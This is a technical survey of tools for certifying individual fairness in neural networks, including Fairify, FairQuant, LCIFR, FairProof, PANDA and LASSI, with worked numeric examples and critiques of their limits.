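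They also tried queries that let one more attribute differ, such as marital status, and others that covered only a particular group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Over four sets of queries, 100 in all, Fairify refuted 86, left 14 undecided, and again proved none, even for the narrower groups.

A network with a known violation may still treat almost everyone consistently. One of the German credit networks had violations in two of its 201 boxes, and Fairify proved the other 199 fair. A global guarantee also has to cover unusual people. In a network for census data, one violating pair consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to the paper, differ only in race.

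A solver may reach only a small part of the input space, as Fairify did on the census network AC7, which has 124 hidden neurons. In a half-hour run, it got to 14 of the 16,000 boxes, proving seven fair and leaving seven undecided. At that pace, all 16,000 would take more than three weeks. An hour-long run used smaller boxes, and therefore more of them, and Fairify got to 21. It proved 15 fair, left six undecided and found no violation, averaging 178 seconds per box. Three of the 15 proofs came only after pruning by guesswork, so they hold for an altered network.

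### From a verdict to a percentage

A pass-or-fail verdict is little help in comparing networks when nearly all of them fail. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) instead computes how much of the input space it can prove fair. It replaces the solver with symbolic intervals, which bound each neuron with two linear formulas in the inputs rather than two numbers. The tool fills in numbers only when it needs them, so terms with the same input can cancel. The method has to approximate only where a ReLU may be either on or off.

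Kim and colleagues explain the procedure on a small hiring network:

o = 0.2 · ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃) − ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

Here x₁ is an interview score from 1 to 5, x₂ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and x₃ is experience from 0 to 5 years. The network recommends hiring when its output o is above 0. A woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.12, while a man with the same record gets −0.48. There are 30 possible pairs of a woman and a man with the same record.

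FairQuant bounds the outputs for women and for men separately. Over the whole space, it gets [−0.2, 2.64] for women and [−0.8, 2.37] for men. Both intervals contain zero, so the result is undecided and FairQuant splits the space. It splits on the attribute with the largest product of steepest possible slope and range width, which here is the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the intervals are [1.49, 2.65] and [1.0, 2.36]. Both are positive, so everyone with these scores gets a positive decision, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. A further split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. Calculating the last 12 pairs by hand shows that the decisions differ in six of them, so a complete analysis would prove 80% of the pairs fair and 20% unfair.

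FairQuant classifies a box as unfair only if one group's interval lies wholly above the threshold and the other's wholly below, so that the two members of every pair in the box get different labels. Fairify needs only one such pair to refute a box. FairQuant leaves a box with both fair and unfair pairs undecided and splits it again. After 15 halvings, it also tests up to ten random pairs from the box. If one is a violation, it stops splitting and counts the whole box as undecided. It stops after 20 halvings in any case. The undecided percentage therefore includes boxes known to contain a violation.

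Kim and colleagues ran both tools on the same 25 networks and on seven of their own, trained on the Compas reoffending data. Each tool had at most about half an hour per network. The table gives the lowest and highest share of the input space that each tool certified.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Networks | Fairify | FairQuant | Longest FairQuant run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 71 seconds |
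| German credit | age | 5 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult | sex | 12 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 8 minutes |
| Compas | race | 7 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 101 seconds |

For AC7, FairQuant certified 32% of the space in four minutes and found 25,588 violating pairs. It found violations in all 32 networks, including the three that Fairify had left undecided. However, Fairify's main results vary sex in the credit data and race in the census data, while FairQuant varies age in the credit data and sex in the census data. Whether AC7's decision ever changes with race therefore remains open.

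FairQuant left nothing undecided on the Compas networks, the largest of which has 10,000 neurons, but this is weaker evidence that the method scales than the size of the networks suggests. Every percentage for these networks is a whole multiple of 1/624, so the input space apparently contains only 624 combinations of the other attributes. Without any verifier, 1,248 runs of a network, one for each combination and race group, would show whether its predictions change with race. The census networks are a harder test. Although they have at most 200 hidden neurons, FairQuant left between 9% and 81% of their input space undecided.

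These percentages also count combinations of attributes, not people. FairQuant treats all values within the limits as equally likely, although Kim and colleagues note that it could weight them by how common they are. Many combinations match no real person. For example, the census data records education both as a code and as a ranked number, and the boxes include pairs in which the two disagree. A network could therefore have a low certified share because it behaves erratically on impossible combinations, or a high one even though its violations are concentrated among actual applicants.

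### Age as an interval and age as a list

Only some of these proofs cover a continuous range of ages. Libra keeps age as an interval. Fairify gives the solver a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. When race is the sensitive attribute, Fairify splits age into bands such as 80 to 89, which doesn't separate any pair because both people in it have the same age. When age itself is sensitive, these bands would separate people whom the check should compare. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the bank data already had age reduced to two values.

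FairQuant needs a list of the sensitive attribute's possible values, because it makes one pass through the network for each value and compares the resulting intervals. Kim and colleagues used Fairify's two-value version of age, and those two values cover the whole range for a network with such an input. For a network that takes age in years, FairQuant would need a separate pass per box for every year, and the proof would not extend to fractional ages.

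### Following the difference between two runs

Comparing two runs of a network is harder than bounding one, partly because there are twice as many neurons, but also because separate output intervals lose the fact that the two people in a pair share every attribute except the sensitive one. Suppose a network ignores sex and approves everyone with an income above some threshold, so no pair can get different labels. In any box that spans the threshold, the score intervals for women and for men both contain zero, the cutoff for approval. The intervals alone don't rule out a woman scoring below zero while the matching man scores above it. With continuous attributes, FairQuant can halve such boxes until it reaches its limit and will still leave a thin layer along the threshold undecided.

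Relational verifiers keep that fact by bounding the difference between the two runs at every neuron. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes how an earlier verifier, RaVeN, does this. The definition of a similar pair gives the difference at the input. At each layer, the difference between the weighted sums depends only on the differences between their inputs, because the constant terms cancel. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the difference between its outputs lies between zero and the difference between its inputs. If the ReLU is off in both runs, the output difference is zero.

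In the toy network, suppose two people have the same x₂ and each has any x₁ in [0, 3]. Their x₁ values differ by at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel, so the inputs to each ReLU also differ by at most 3, and so do the outputs. The scores can therefore differ by at most 0.1 · 3 + 0.1 · 3 = 0.6. This is the true maximum, but proving that both people get the same label also requires bounds on the individual scores.

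The relational bounds also become loose in larger networks. A verifier that uses straight-line bounds has to enclose positive and negative differences between the two runs at once, and the enclosure includes combinations that no ReLU can produce. The paper's own tool, SABRE, published in August 2026, reduces this error by splitting on the sign of a difference. One case covers a neuron that receives a larger input in the first run, and the other covers a neuron that receives a larger input in the second. In each case, straight lines enclose the possible outputs exactly. Ordinary branch and bound splits instead on whether one neuron in one run is on or off. SABRE chooses the next split by estimating which one will tighten the final bound most.

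SABRE solved more problems, in less time, than methods that split individual neurons. It is still incomplete because it approximates individual ReLUs. Its 817 test problems concern global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two inputs that differ slightly. The networks tested steer aircraft away from collisions or recognise digits, objects and traffic signs. None of the problems uses fairness data, and results for small input differences may not hold when age varies across a whole range.

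The field's annual competition doesn't fill the gap either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, none of them about fairness. The most similar benchmarks include one on monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never lowers the output, which, like fairness, involves comparing two runs. The winning tool was α,β-CROWN, a robustness verifier that Kim and colleagues had tried on two merged copies of a network. In that test, it found violating pairs within seconds but could not report what share of the input space was fair. Until 2026, the competition's standard format had no direct way to state a property of two runs of one network. The new version has one, so a fairness benchmark is now possible.

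## Passing a guarantee from one party to another

All the verifiers described so far need the whole model in one place, from the applicant's record to the decision, which isn't always possible. A company may have one team that holds the customer records and several others that build models from a processed version of them. LCIFR, a system from 2020, splits a certificate between the team that processes the data and the team that uses it. A bank may own the whole model but refuse to show it to the customer who wants the proof. FairProof, from 2024, lets the bank prove its result to the customer without revealing the model.

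*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three parties. A data regulator defines which people count as similar. A data producer holds the records and trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a short list of numbers called a code. A data consumer receives the codes and trains a classifier on them. The consumer needs neither the regulator's definition nor the original records.

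### Similarity as a formula

The regulator defines similarity with a formula φ(x, x′), which is true or false for any two people. In the paper's running example, two people are similar if they agree on every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α in every numerical one. A formula can compare linear expressions in the features and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". It can't contain squares, because the later proof uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

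A formula that uses "or" can set different tolerances for different people. One formula for the Adult census data allows an age difference of up to 2.63 years between two people below the median age of 37 and up to 5.26 years between two people above it. A formula for law school applicants ranks white students and all other students separately by grades. Two students from different groups count as similar if their ranks are close, even if their grades are far apart.

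Most of the formulas in the experiments are simpler. Some let one or two categorical attributes vary freely, some let every numerical feature shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations (about four years of age in the Adult dataset), and some do both. The formula that allows only numerical shifts describes ordinary robustness, since no sensitive category changes.

A regulator could also let age vary from 18 to 90, because the method accepts any range for a numerical feature. Ruoss and colleagues did not try this. They let age vary in their Health data, but as a categorical attribute.

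### Training the encoder

The producer wants similar people to have nearly the same code:

φ(x, x′) ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ

Here f is the encoder, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate of the code. The producer and the consumer agree on δ in advance.

Gradient-based training needs a loss that changes gradually, but a logical formula is only true or false. Ruoss and colleagues therefore use DL2, an earlier method for translating logical formulas into training losses. For a similar pair, the loss is max(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ, 0). If δ is 0.1 and the two codes differ by 0.25, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the codes are within 0.1 of each other.

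For each person x in the training data, a gradient search looks for the similar person x′ with the largest loss, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that loss. Categories such as race have no intermediate values for the search to pass through, so it uses mixtures, for example 0.7 of one category and 0.3 of another, with the shares always adding up to 1. These mixtures are used only in training, and the later proof considers only real categories.

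An encoder that gave everyone the same code would have zero similarity loss but be useless for prediction. To prevent this, the producer trains a temporary classifier alongside the encoder and minimises the prediction loss plus γ times the similarity loss. The consumer later trains its own classifier, preferably one whose prediction stays the same when each coordinate of the code changes by up to δ.

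### The radius and the theorem

Training may still leave some similar people with codes more than δ apart. For each person x, the producer therefore computes how far apart the codes really get:

ε = the largest ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x′ in the similarity set S(x)

This takes one MILP for each coordinate of the code. Each free categorical feature gets a set of binary variables, exactly one of which must equal 1, and each numerical feature gets a lower and an upper limit. The ReLUs are encoded exactly, as in the MILP methods above. ε is the largest of the results, and the producer sends the consumer both ε and the code z = f(x).

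The consumer then solves an ordinary robustness problem. Let h be its classifier, which gives each label a score, and let y be the label it predicts for z. For every other label y′, the consumer computes the largest value of h_y′(z′) − h_y(z′) over the box of codes z′ that lie within ε of z in every coordinate. If all these values are below zero, the theorem guarantees that everyone in S(x) gets the same prediction as x.

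The encoder maps everyone in S(x) into the box, by the definition of ε, and the consumer has checked that everything in the box gets label y, so everyone in S(x) gets label y. The guarantee is local, so each party repeats its half of the proof for each new person.

Suppose an applicant is 40 and earns 30 (in thousands), and the similarity set allows any age from 18 to 90 and any income from 29 to 31. The encoder produces two coordinates:

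z₁ = 0.05 · income + 0.002 · age

z₂ = 0.004 · ReLU(age − 30)

The applicant's code is (1.58, 0.04). Within the similarity set, z₁ moves by at most 0.15 and z₂ by at most 0.20, both at age 90, so ε is 0.20. If the consumer approves everyone for whom z₁ − z₂ − 1.1 is positive, the applicant scores 0.44. The lowest score when each coordinate can move by up to ε is 1.38 − 0.24 − 1.1 = 0.04, which is still positive, so the applicant's approval is certified for every age and income in the set.

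If the consumer raises the threshold from 1.1 to 1.2, the worst point in the box scores −0.06 and the certificate fails. Everyone in the similarity set would still be approved, with scores of at least 0.19. The worst point combines a low z₁ with a high z₂, which no similar person has, because only old age produces a high z₂ and it also raises z₁. Splitting the proof between the two parties can therefore leave a fair prediction uncertified, because the consumer knows the size of the box but not which points in it come from real inputs.

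The consumer also has to trust the ε it is given. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the producer deliberately learns a discriminatory encoding or ignores the regulator's formula. A careless consumer does less harm, because a classifier that changes its prediction within the box gets no certificate.

Some group-fairness methods require nothing from the consumer. In *FARE* (2022), the producer's certificate covers any classifier trained on the codes, including one built to discriminate. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also covers any later task or model, at a chosen confidence level. It limits how much the rate of positive predictions differs between groups, so it doesn't guarantee that two similar people get the same decision.

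### Certified shares in 2020

Ruoss and colleagues used small models. The encoder had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and produced codes of 20 numbers, and the consumer's classifier was logistic regression. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an ordinary encoder (γ = 0) and the second is for LCIFR. "Shifts" means that numerical features may also move by 0.3 standard deviations.

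| Dataset | Free attributes | Certified, no shifts | Certified, with shifts | Accuracy, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 79.9% → 100% | 47.5% → 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% |
| Compas | race | 90.9% → 100% | 30.9% → 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% |
| Crime | state | 78.3% → 100% | 6.2% → 63.3% | 84.4% → 81.5% |
| German | sex | 88.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% |
| Health | age, sex | 64.1% → 99.8% | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% |
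| Law School | race, sex | 25.6% → 51.1% | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% |

The shares without shifts are less impressive than they look. The free attributes are all categorical, so running the model on every combination would settle each case, and deleting their columns would bring every share to 100%. The results with shifts are a better test because those similarity sets are infinite and can't be checked one by one. Law School did worst, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to a low γ of 0.1.

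A model can also get certificates by giving nearly everyone the same answer, as LCIFR with shifts did on the German dataset. In that test set, 71.0% of people are good credit risks, so calling everyone a good risk would be right more often than the model was. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 49.8%, no better than random guessing, so its certified share of 95.5% has little value. On the other datasets, balanced accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

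The same effect appears in a transfer experiment on the Health data. The producer trained a single encoder for one outcome, an index of ten-year mortality, and the consumer used the codes to predict that outcome and five groups of medical conditions. Ranking the six tasks from highest to lowest balanced accuracy (70.8% to 56.0%) also ranks them from lowest to highest certified share (86.1% to 98.4%). For the task with the highest certified share, the classifier was slightly less accurate than one that always predicts the more common answer.

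The effect of adversarial training by the consumer depends on its classifier. For logistic regression, it raised the certified share by at most about 7 percentage points. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, it raised the certified share on Health from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average. Ruoss and colleagues also tried an encoder with 200 hidden neurons and codes of 200 numbers on Adult, allowing only numerical shifts. The exact solver certified 92.6% of people in 31.9 seconds each, and a looser linear approximation certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds.

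*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) extends the split between producer and consumer to images. Zhang and Sun later included LCIFR in a comparison of training methods.

### Proving a radius without showing the model

In FairProof's setting, a bank owns the whole model and a customer has no reason to believe what the bank reports about it. The bank could compute a certificate on a fair model and make its decisions with a different one. Yadav and colleagues want each customer to receive a prediction, a certified radius and a proof that both come from the same hidden model the bank uses for everyone else.

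The certified radius is again the smallest distance to a decision boundary across all combinations of sensitive values. To measure each distance, Yadav and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, GeoCert. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat walls, and it is linear within each region because every neuron there stays on or stays off. GeoCert starts in the customer's region, lists the distances to its walls and goes to the nearest one. If the decision changes at that wall, the search ends. Otherwise, it crosses into the next region, adds that region's walls to the list and goes to the nearest wall on the list.

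Finding the exact distance to a wall requires an optimisation that would take a lot of computation to prove cryptographically. FairProof instead uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall, which takes only simple arithmetic. For a two-dimensional example, suppose a customer is at (0, 0) and the wall is the part of the line x₂ = 3 where x₁ ≥ 4. The wall is 5 away and the line is 3 away, so FairProof would use 3. This shortcut can make the reported radius too small but never too large.

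However, the printed algorithm measures the distance to the nearest boundary for each sensitive value but never compares the predictions for those values. Suppose a model approves men with a standardised income above −1 and women with one above 1. For a customer with an income of 0, the nearest boundary is 1 away in both cases, so the algorithm would return a radius of 1, even though the model approves men with that income and rejects women. The paper's theorem rules out such a result, so the algorithm needs an extra step to make the theorem true. The bank could prove the prediction for each sensitive value and show that the predictions all agree.

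Even with that step, a small radius may mean only that the customer is near the threshold. In the experiments, networks trained with stronger regularisation, which keeps weights small, had larger radii. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that the radius separates fair models from unfair ones, but regularisation also makes a network less sensitive to ordinary features.

### The commitment and the proof

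Before it serves any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short string. Nobody can read the weights from the string, and the bank can't later claim it committed to different ones. Every customer's proof refers to this string, so every customer gets the same model. Yadav and colleagues rely on existing commitment schemes and did not implement one.

A zero-knowledge proof then lets the bank show that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. An honest bank can always convince the customer, and a cheating bank has only a negligible chance of doing so. The customer learns the prediction, the radius and how many walls the search visited. The network's layout is public.

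A proof of the entire algorithm would have to cover every region of the network, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. FairProof proves only the steps of the search that the bank actually made:

- The first region comes from the committed weights and contains the customer.
- Each distance is correct, and each wall was the nearest one left on the list.
- Each new region shares the wall just crossed and differs from the previous region in the state of a single neuron.
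- The search stopped at a wall where the scores for the possible labels are equal.

The bank also proves that it reported the smallest radius and that the model produced the prediction. It can prepare some of these proofs before any customer arrives.

The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers with six to ten neurons in total. On average, the bank took 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per customer to produce a proof, after 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of setup. The customer needed only seconds to check the proof. For the German credit data, the fastest case, the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Yadav and colleagues expect the method to become impractical for very large models and suggest verifying only the last layers of those models.

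Other systems prove group fairness for much larger hidden models. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) handles networks with tens of millions of parameters by checking the answers a service gives its clients. *FairZK* (2025) computes a fairness bound from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, and produces a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A customer can't use either result to show that their own decision would stay the same if their sex or age were different.

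### From two values to every age

FairProof loops over a finite list of sensitive values, so it cannot cover real-valued age. In the experiments, the sensitive attribute was either sex or foreign-worker status, each with only two values. If proof time grew in proportion to the number of values, covering the 73 whole-year ages from 18 to 90 would take between about 43 minutes and three hours per customer.

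To cover a continuous range of ages, the search would have to start from the whole line of inputs that match the customer in everything but age. The bank would first prove that the prediction is constant in every region the line crosses, then measure the distance from the line to the nearest decision boundary. GeoCert grows a ball around one point, so starting from a line would require a different search and new proofs for its steps.

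Another option is to bound the network over a box of inputs. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in zero knowledge. Its system, PANDA, uses CROWN, a method that encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and combines the lines into bounds on the final scores. The bank must prove that each line is valid over an entire interval.

For a ReLU, checking the upper line at the two ends of the interval is enough to show that it holds for every input in between. In the toy network of the earlier sections, a ReLU's input z ranges from −6 to 9. The line 0.6z + 3.6 equals the ReLU's output at both ends, 0 and 9. Because the ReLU's graph never bends downwards, it lies on or below the line everywhere in between. To cover the whole interval for S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, Zhong and colleagues also check two points where the curve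 is as steep as the line.

PANDA's box has the same width in every feature. The final bound uses only the two ends of each feature's interval, so the same kind of proof should work for a box that spans all ages but only a narrow band of incomes. Zhong and colleagues did not try such a box. CROWN's lines fit less closely over long intervals, so the bank would probably have to split the age range and prove each part separately.

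The largest networks Zhong and colleagues tested have 2.9 million parameters and recognise handwritten digits. A proof for one that uses ReLUs takes just under four minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. They also ran FairProof, reimplementing its setup phase because that code was never released. On one of FairProof's own networks for Adult, FairProof took 66 seconds and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was far smaller (19 kilobytes against 4 megabytes) and quicker to check. In five attempts on the smallest digit network, FairProof ran out of time four times and out of memory once.

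These times are for a version of PANDA that doesn't yet hide the model. Zhong and colleagues left out the zero-knowledge cryptography for simplicity and estimate that it would multiply the bank's time by a small constant. The proofs also apply to a network whose numbers are rounded to multiples of a small unit. On the FairProof network, where rounding was coarsest, the results differed by 12.6% from the unrounded calculation. There is no proof that a certificate for the rounded network holds for the original.

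In both systems, the bank sees the customer's data. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where both the model and the input are confidential. According to Zhong and colleagues, this method assumes that the company follows the protocol honestly, and outsiders can't check the result.

### When the model changes after the check

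A certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't carry over when a company retrains its model. Under FairProof, an update requires a new commitment, new setup work and a new proof for each customer. LCIFR needs less rework if only the consumer's classifier changes, because the codes and radii stay valid and the consumer repeats only its half of the certification. If the producer retrains the encoder, both parties must repeat their halves.

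Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study which updates preserve the result of an earlier audit. Their results concern statistical parity, a form of group fairness, and not individual fairness. They measure parity by the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, so approval rates of 60% and 50% give a gap of 0.10.

An earlier proposal by Yan and Zhang allowed an update only if the new model gave the same answers on the audited cases. Those cases nearly determine the model, so the rule left almost no room for change. Ajarra and Basu require only that the gap stay the same. The auditor sees a sample of the old model's decisions and knows what type of model the company plans to use next, such as a random forest. In weak auditing, the auditor looks for one model of the new type whose gap matches the old model's as closely as possible,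 and in strong auditing, for all such models.

The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how varied the new models can be. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula for weak auditing gives about 86,000 decisions. For infinite families of models, the number grows with the SP dimension, a new measure that reflects how many different patterns of decisions the family can produce across the two groups. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no number of samples is enough to audit a family with infinite VC dimension, meaning one that can fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. Networks of a fixed size have finite VC dimension, so this result doesn't apply to them.

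In the experiments, a company replaces a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on Compas and 0.008 on a student performance dataset. According to the text, errors for the selected models stay below the tolerance of 0.005, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) also deals with group disparities and examines the reliability of before-and-after comparisons when a model is updated.

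An update can preserve the gap between two groups' approval rates while completely changing individual decisions. Approval rates of 50% and 60% give the same gap as 60% and 50%, so an update can reverse which group has the advantage and still pass. A company could also replace a model that ignores sex with one that approves the richer half of men and the poorer half of women. If the old model approved half of each group, the gap remains zero, but almost everyone's decision now depends on their sex.

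An individual certificate remains valid after an update if the scores change by less than the certificate's margin. In the example with two code coordinates, the lowest score in the box was 0.04. If a new classifier's scores differ from the old ones by less than 0.04 everywhere in the box, the applicant is still approved and the certificate still holds. Proving this would require bounding the difference between two networks over a continuous set. For a single applicant, it may be easier to certify the new classifier from scratch.

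## Skin tone and age in face images

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, by Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, introduces LASSI (2022), a system that can certify that a prediction stays the same while skin tone or apparent age changes continuously. A photograph has no column for these attributes that a verifier could vary, so LASSI defines similar people through the internal codes of a model that generates faces. If the verifier let each of the 12,288 brightness values in a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels vary within an interval, nearly all the pictures in the resulting set would be noise. LASSI keeps LCIFR's division between data producer and data consumer.

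### A line of similar faces

LASSI uses Glow, an image generator from 2018. Glow's encoder E turns an image into a code of the same length, and its decoder D turns a code into an image. Decoding an image's code recovers the image exactly.

Glow can do this because it chains many steps that are easy to reverse. A typical step splits the numbers into two halves, leaves the first half unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the second. Suppose the first half is 2, and a small network turns it into a scale of 3 and a shift of 1. A 5 in the second half then becomes 3 · 5 + 1 = 16. To reverse the step, the decoder computes the same scale and shift from the unchanged 2 and gets (16 − 1) / 3 = 5. LASSI's version of Glow has four blocks of 32 such steps.

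Moving a code in a straight line through latent space, the space of all codes, can gradually change one visible feature of a face. To find the direction for skin tone, Peychev and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, including "pale skin" and "young". They subtract the average code of the faces without the "pale skin" label from the average code of the faces with it. The difference is the attribute vector a. If codes had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for pale faces and (1, 2) for the others, a would be (2, −1).

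The similarity set of a photograph x with code z = E(x) is then a line segment:

S(x) = {z + t · a : |t| ≤ ε}

With ε = 1, the setting in most of the experiments, a face with code (0, 4) has a similarity set that runs from (−2, 5) to (2, 3). Peychev and colleagues chose this length after looking at decoded images and judging them realistic. For several attributes, the set contains all codes z + t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … for which the squared t values sum to at most ε². With two attributes, either can reach t = 1 if the other stays at 0, but each can reach only about 0.71 if both change equally.

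The segment is centred on the person in the photograph, so two people get different ranges of skin tone. A certificate for age covers part of the direction from older-looking to younger-looking faces. CelebA only records whether a face looks young, so t does not correspond to a number of years and the certificate can't be restated as a range such as 18 to 90.

Decoding the segment gives a complicated curve in pixel space, which would be hard to specify for a verifier. LASSI avoids this because the certified model begins with Glow's encoder, which maps every image on the curve back to its point on the segment. The proof therefore only has to cover what happens to the segment after encoding. By contrast, a generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder, and a variational autoencoder reproduces its input only approximately, so a proof built on either would concern a near copy of the applicant's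 photograph.

### Training the representation

The data producer trains a network R that turns Glow's code into a representation of 512 numbers. R has two hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 neurons, far more than LCIFR's solver could handle. The data consumer trains a classifier C on the representations, and in these experiments C is linear.

R should place similar faces close together. For each training image, the producer draws ten random points from the segment, measures how far each one's representation is from the original's, and penalises the largest distance. Random search works well here because a segment has only one dimension. As in LCIFR, the prediction loss of a temporary classifier keeps the representation useful. If the later task is unknown, a third loss trains R to keep the information another network needs to reconstruct Glow's code.

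Peychev and colleagues compare LASSI with an ordinary model, trained without the distance penalty, and with a model that gets the ten extra faces as training examples. Neither training method gives a guarantee for the points between the samples. LASSI gets its guarantee by adding noise, once to the classifier's input and once along the attribute vector.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, replaces a classifier with a vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. If the leading label wins by a wide margin, a small shift of the input cannot overturn the vote, whatever is inside the classifier. The vote is provably constant within the radius

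d_rs = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since the shares sum to at most 1, one can set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

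If a classifier outputs "smiling" whenever a certain coordinate is positive, and that coordinate is 5 at the input, then noise with σ = 2.5 must push it down by at least two standard deviations to change the label. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the share p_A is 0.977, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, and the radius is 2.5 × 2 = 5, exactly the distance to the boundary. A straight boundary like this one is the worst case because no other classifier with the same vote share at the input loses votes faster as the input moves, so the formula is safe for every classifier.

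LASSI cannot compute the vote shares exactly, so it estimates them from 100,000 noisy copies and accepts a probability of α = 0.001 that its lower bound is wrong. This limits the radius, because the true share may be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 votes agree. A true share of p gives a unanimous result with probability p^100,000, which is 0.001 at p ≈ 0.99993. The largest provable share is therefore about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, the radius cannot exceed about 3.81σ, which is about 38 for σ = 10 and 9.5 for σ = 2.5.

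### An earlier use on tables

Yeom and Fredrikson introduced smoothing to individual fairness in 2020, for tabular data and EEG recordings. They didn't want to fix a distance measure between people in advance, so they looked for the smallest one under which a given model is already individually fair. People can then judge whether that measure is reasonable. For a linear regression, the measure is the sum of the differences in each feature, weighted by the sizes of the model's coefficients.

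The smallest distance is hard to find for a neural network. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore choose a distance and add enough noise to make the network obey it. Their smoothed model outputs the vote shares instead of the winning label. If feature i gets Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πw_i), then for any two people x and x′ and any two-label classifier,

|difference in vote share| ≤ √(Σ w_i · (x_i − x′_i)²)

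When one feature moves slightly, the vote share changes by at most the peak height of the noise's bell curve per unit moved. Wider noise has a lower peak, which makes this limit smaller. The limit holds for every input and requires no analysis of the network.

The noise has to be very wide when a sensitive attribute covers a long range. To limit the effect of one year of age on the prediction to 0.01, the noise on age needs a standard deviation of about 40 years, and the predictions for two people aged 18 and 90 could still differ by up to 0.72. By the same formula, limiting that difference to 0.05 takes a standard deviation of about 575 years, which amounts to deleting the age column.

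In practice the vote shares are estimated from a sample. With 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that a given pair exceeds the bound by more than 0.01 is at most 0.00018. Yeom and Fredrikson tested the method on data about income, reoffending, epileptic seizures, and a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting. They set the weights w_i in proportion to those of a logistic regression on the same data. The networks smoothed with Gaussian noise roughly matched or beat the logistic regression. On the seizure data, the plain network was 96.6% accurate and the logistic regression 82.2%, and two of the three smoothed versions came within 0.2 percentage points of the plain network. Laplace noise works with more kinds of distance and with more than two labels, but it did worse because it more often produces copies very unlike the original.

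These accuracies come from picking the label with the most votes. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that this loses the guarantee, because the label changes abruptly where the vote is tied. The choice of weights is another limitation, because if the logistic regression relied heavily on age, the distance allows the smoothed network to do the same.

### Center smoothing

For a photograph, LASSI has to show that all faces on the segment have representations close to one another. It smooths R with a method from *Center Smoothing* (2021), which handles functions that output a list of numbers rather than a label. LASSI adds noise only to t, the position along the attribute vector, and the noise has a standard deviation σ_cs of 0.65. It draws 10,000 values of t around the original face and computes R for each. The smoothed representation, r_cs, is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least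 half of the outputs.

The guarantee bounds how far the centre can move as the face moves along the segment. The first step is to draw a larger ball of radius ρ around r_cs. This ball must still contain more than half of the outputs when the noise is centred on any other face in the set. Moving the noise by ε can lower a ball's share of the outputs from p to as little as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ_cs), again by the argument about straight boundaries. For ε = 1 and σ_cs = 0.65, a ball that starts with about 94% of the outputs will keep at least half.

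The other face's own smallest ball has a radius of at most ρ, because the ball around r_cs already contains more than half of that face's outputs. The two balls' shares of these outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap and their centres are at most 2ρ apart. LASSI computes such a bound, d_cs, from samples and an approximate centre, with an allowed error probability of 0.01.

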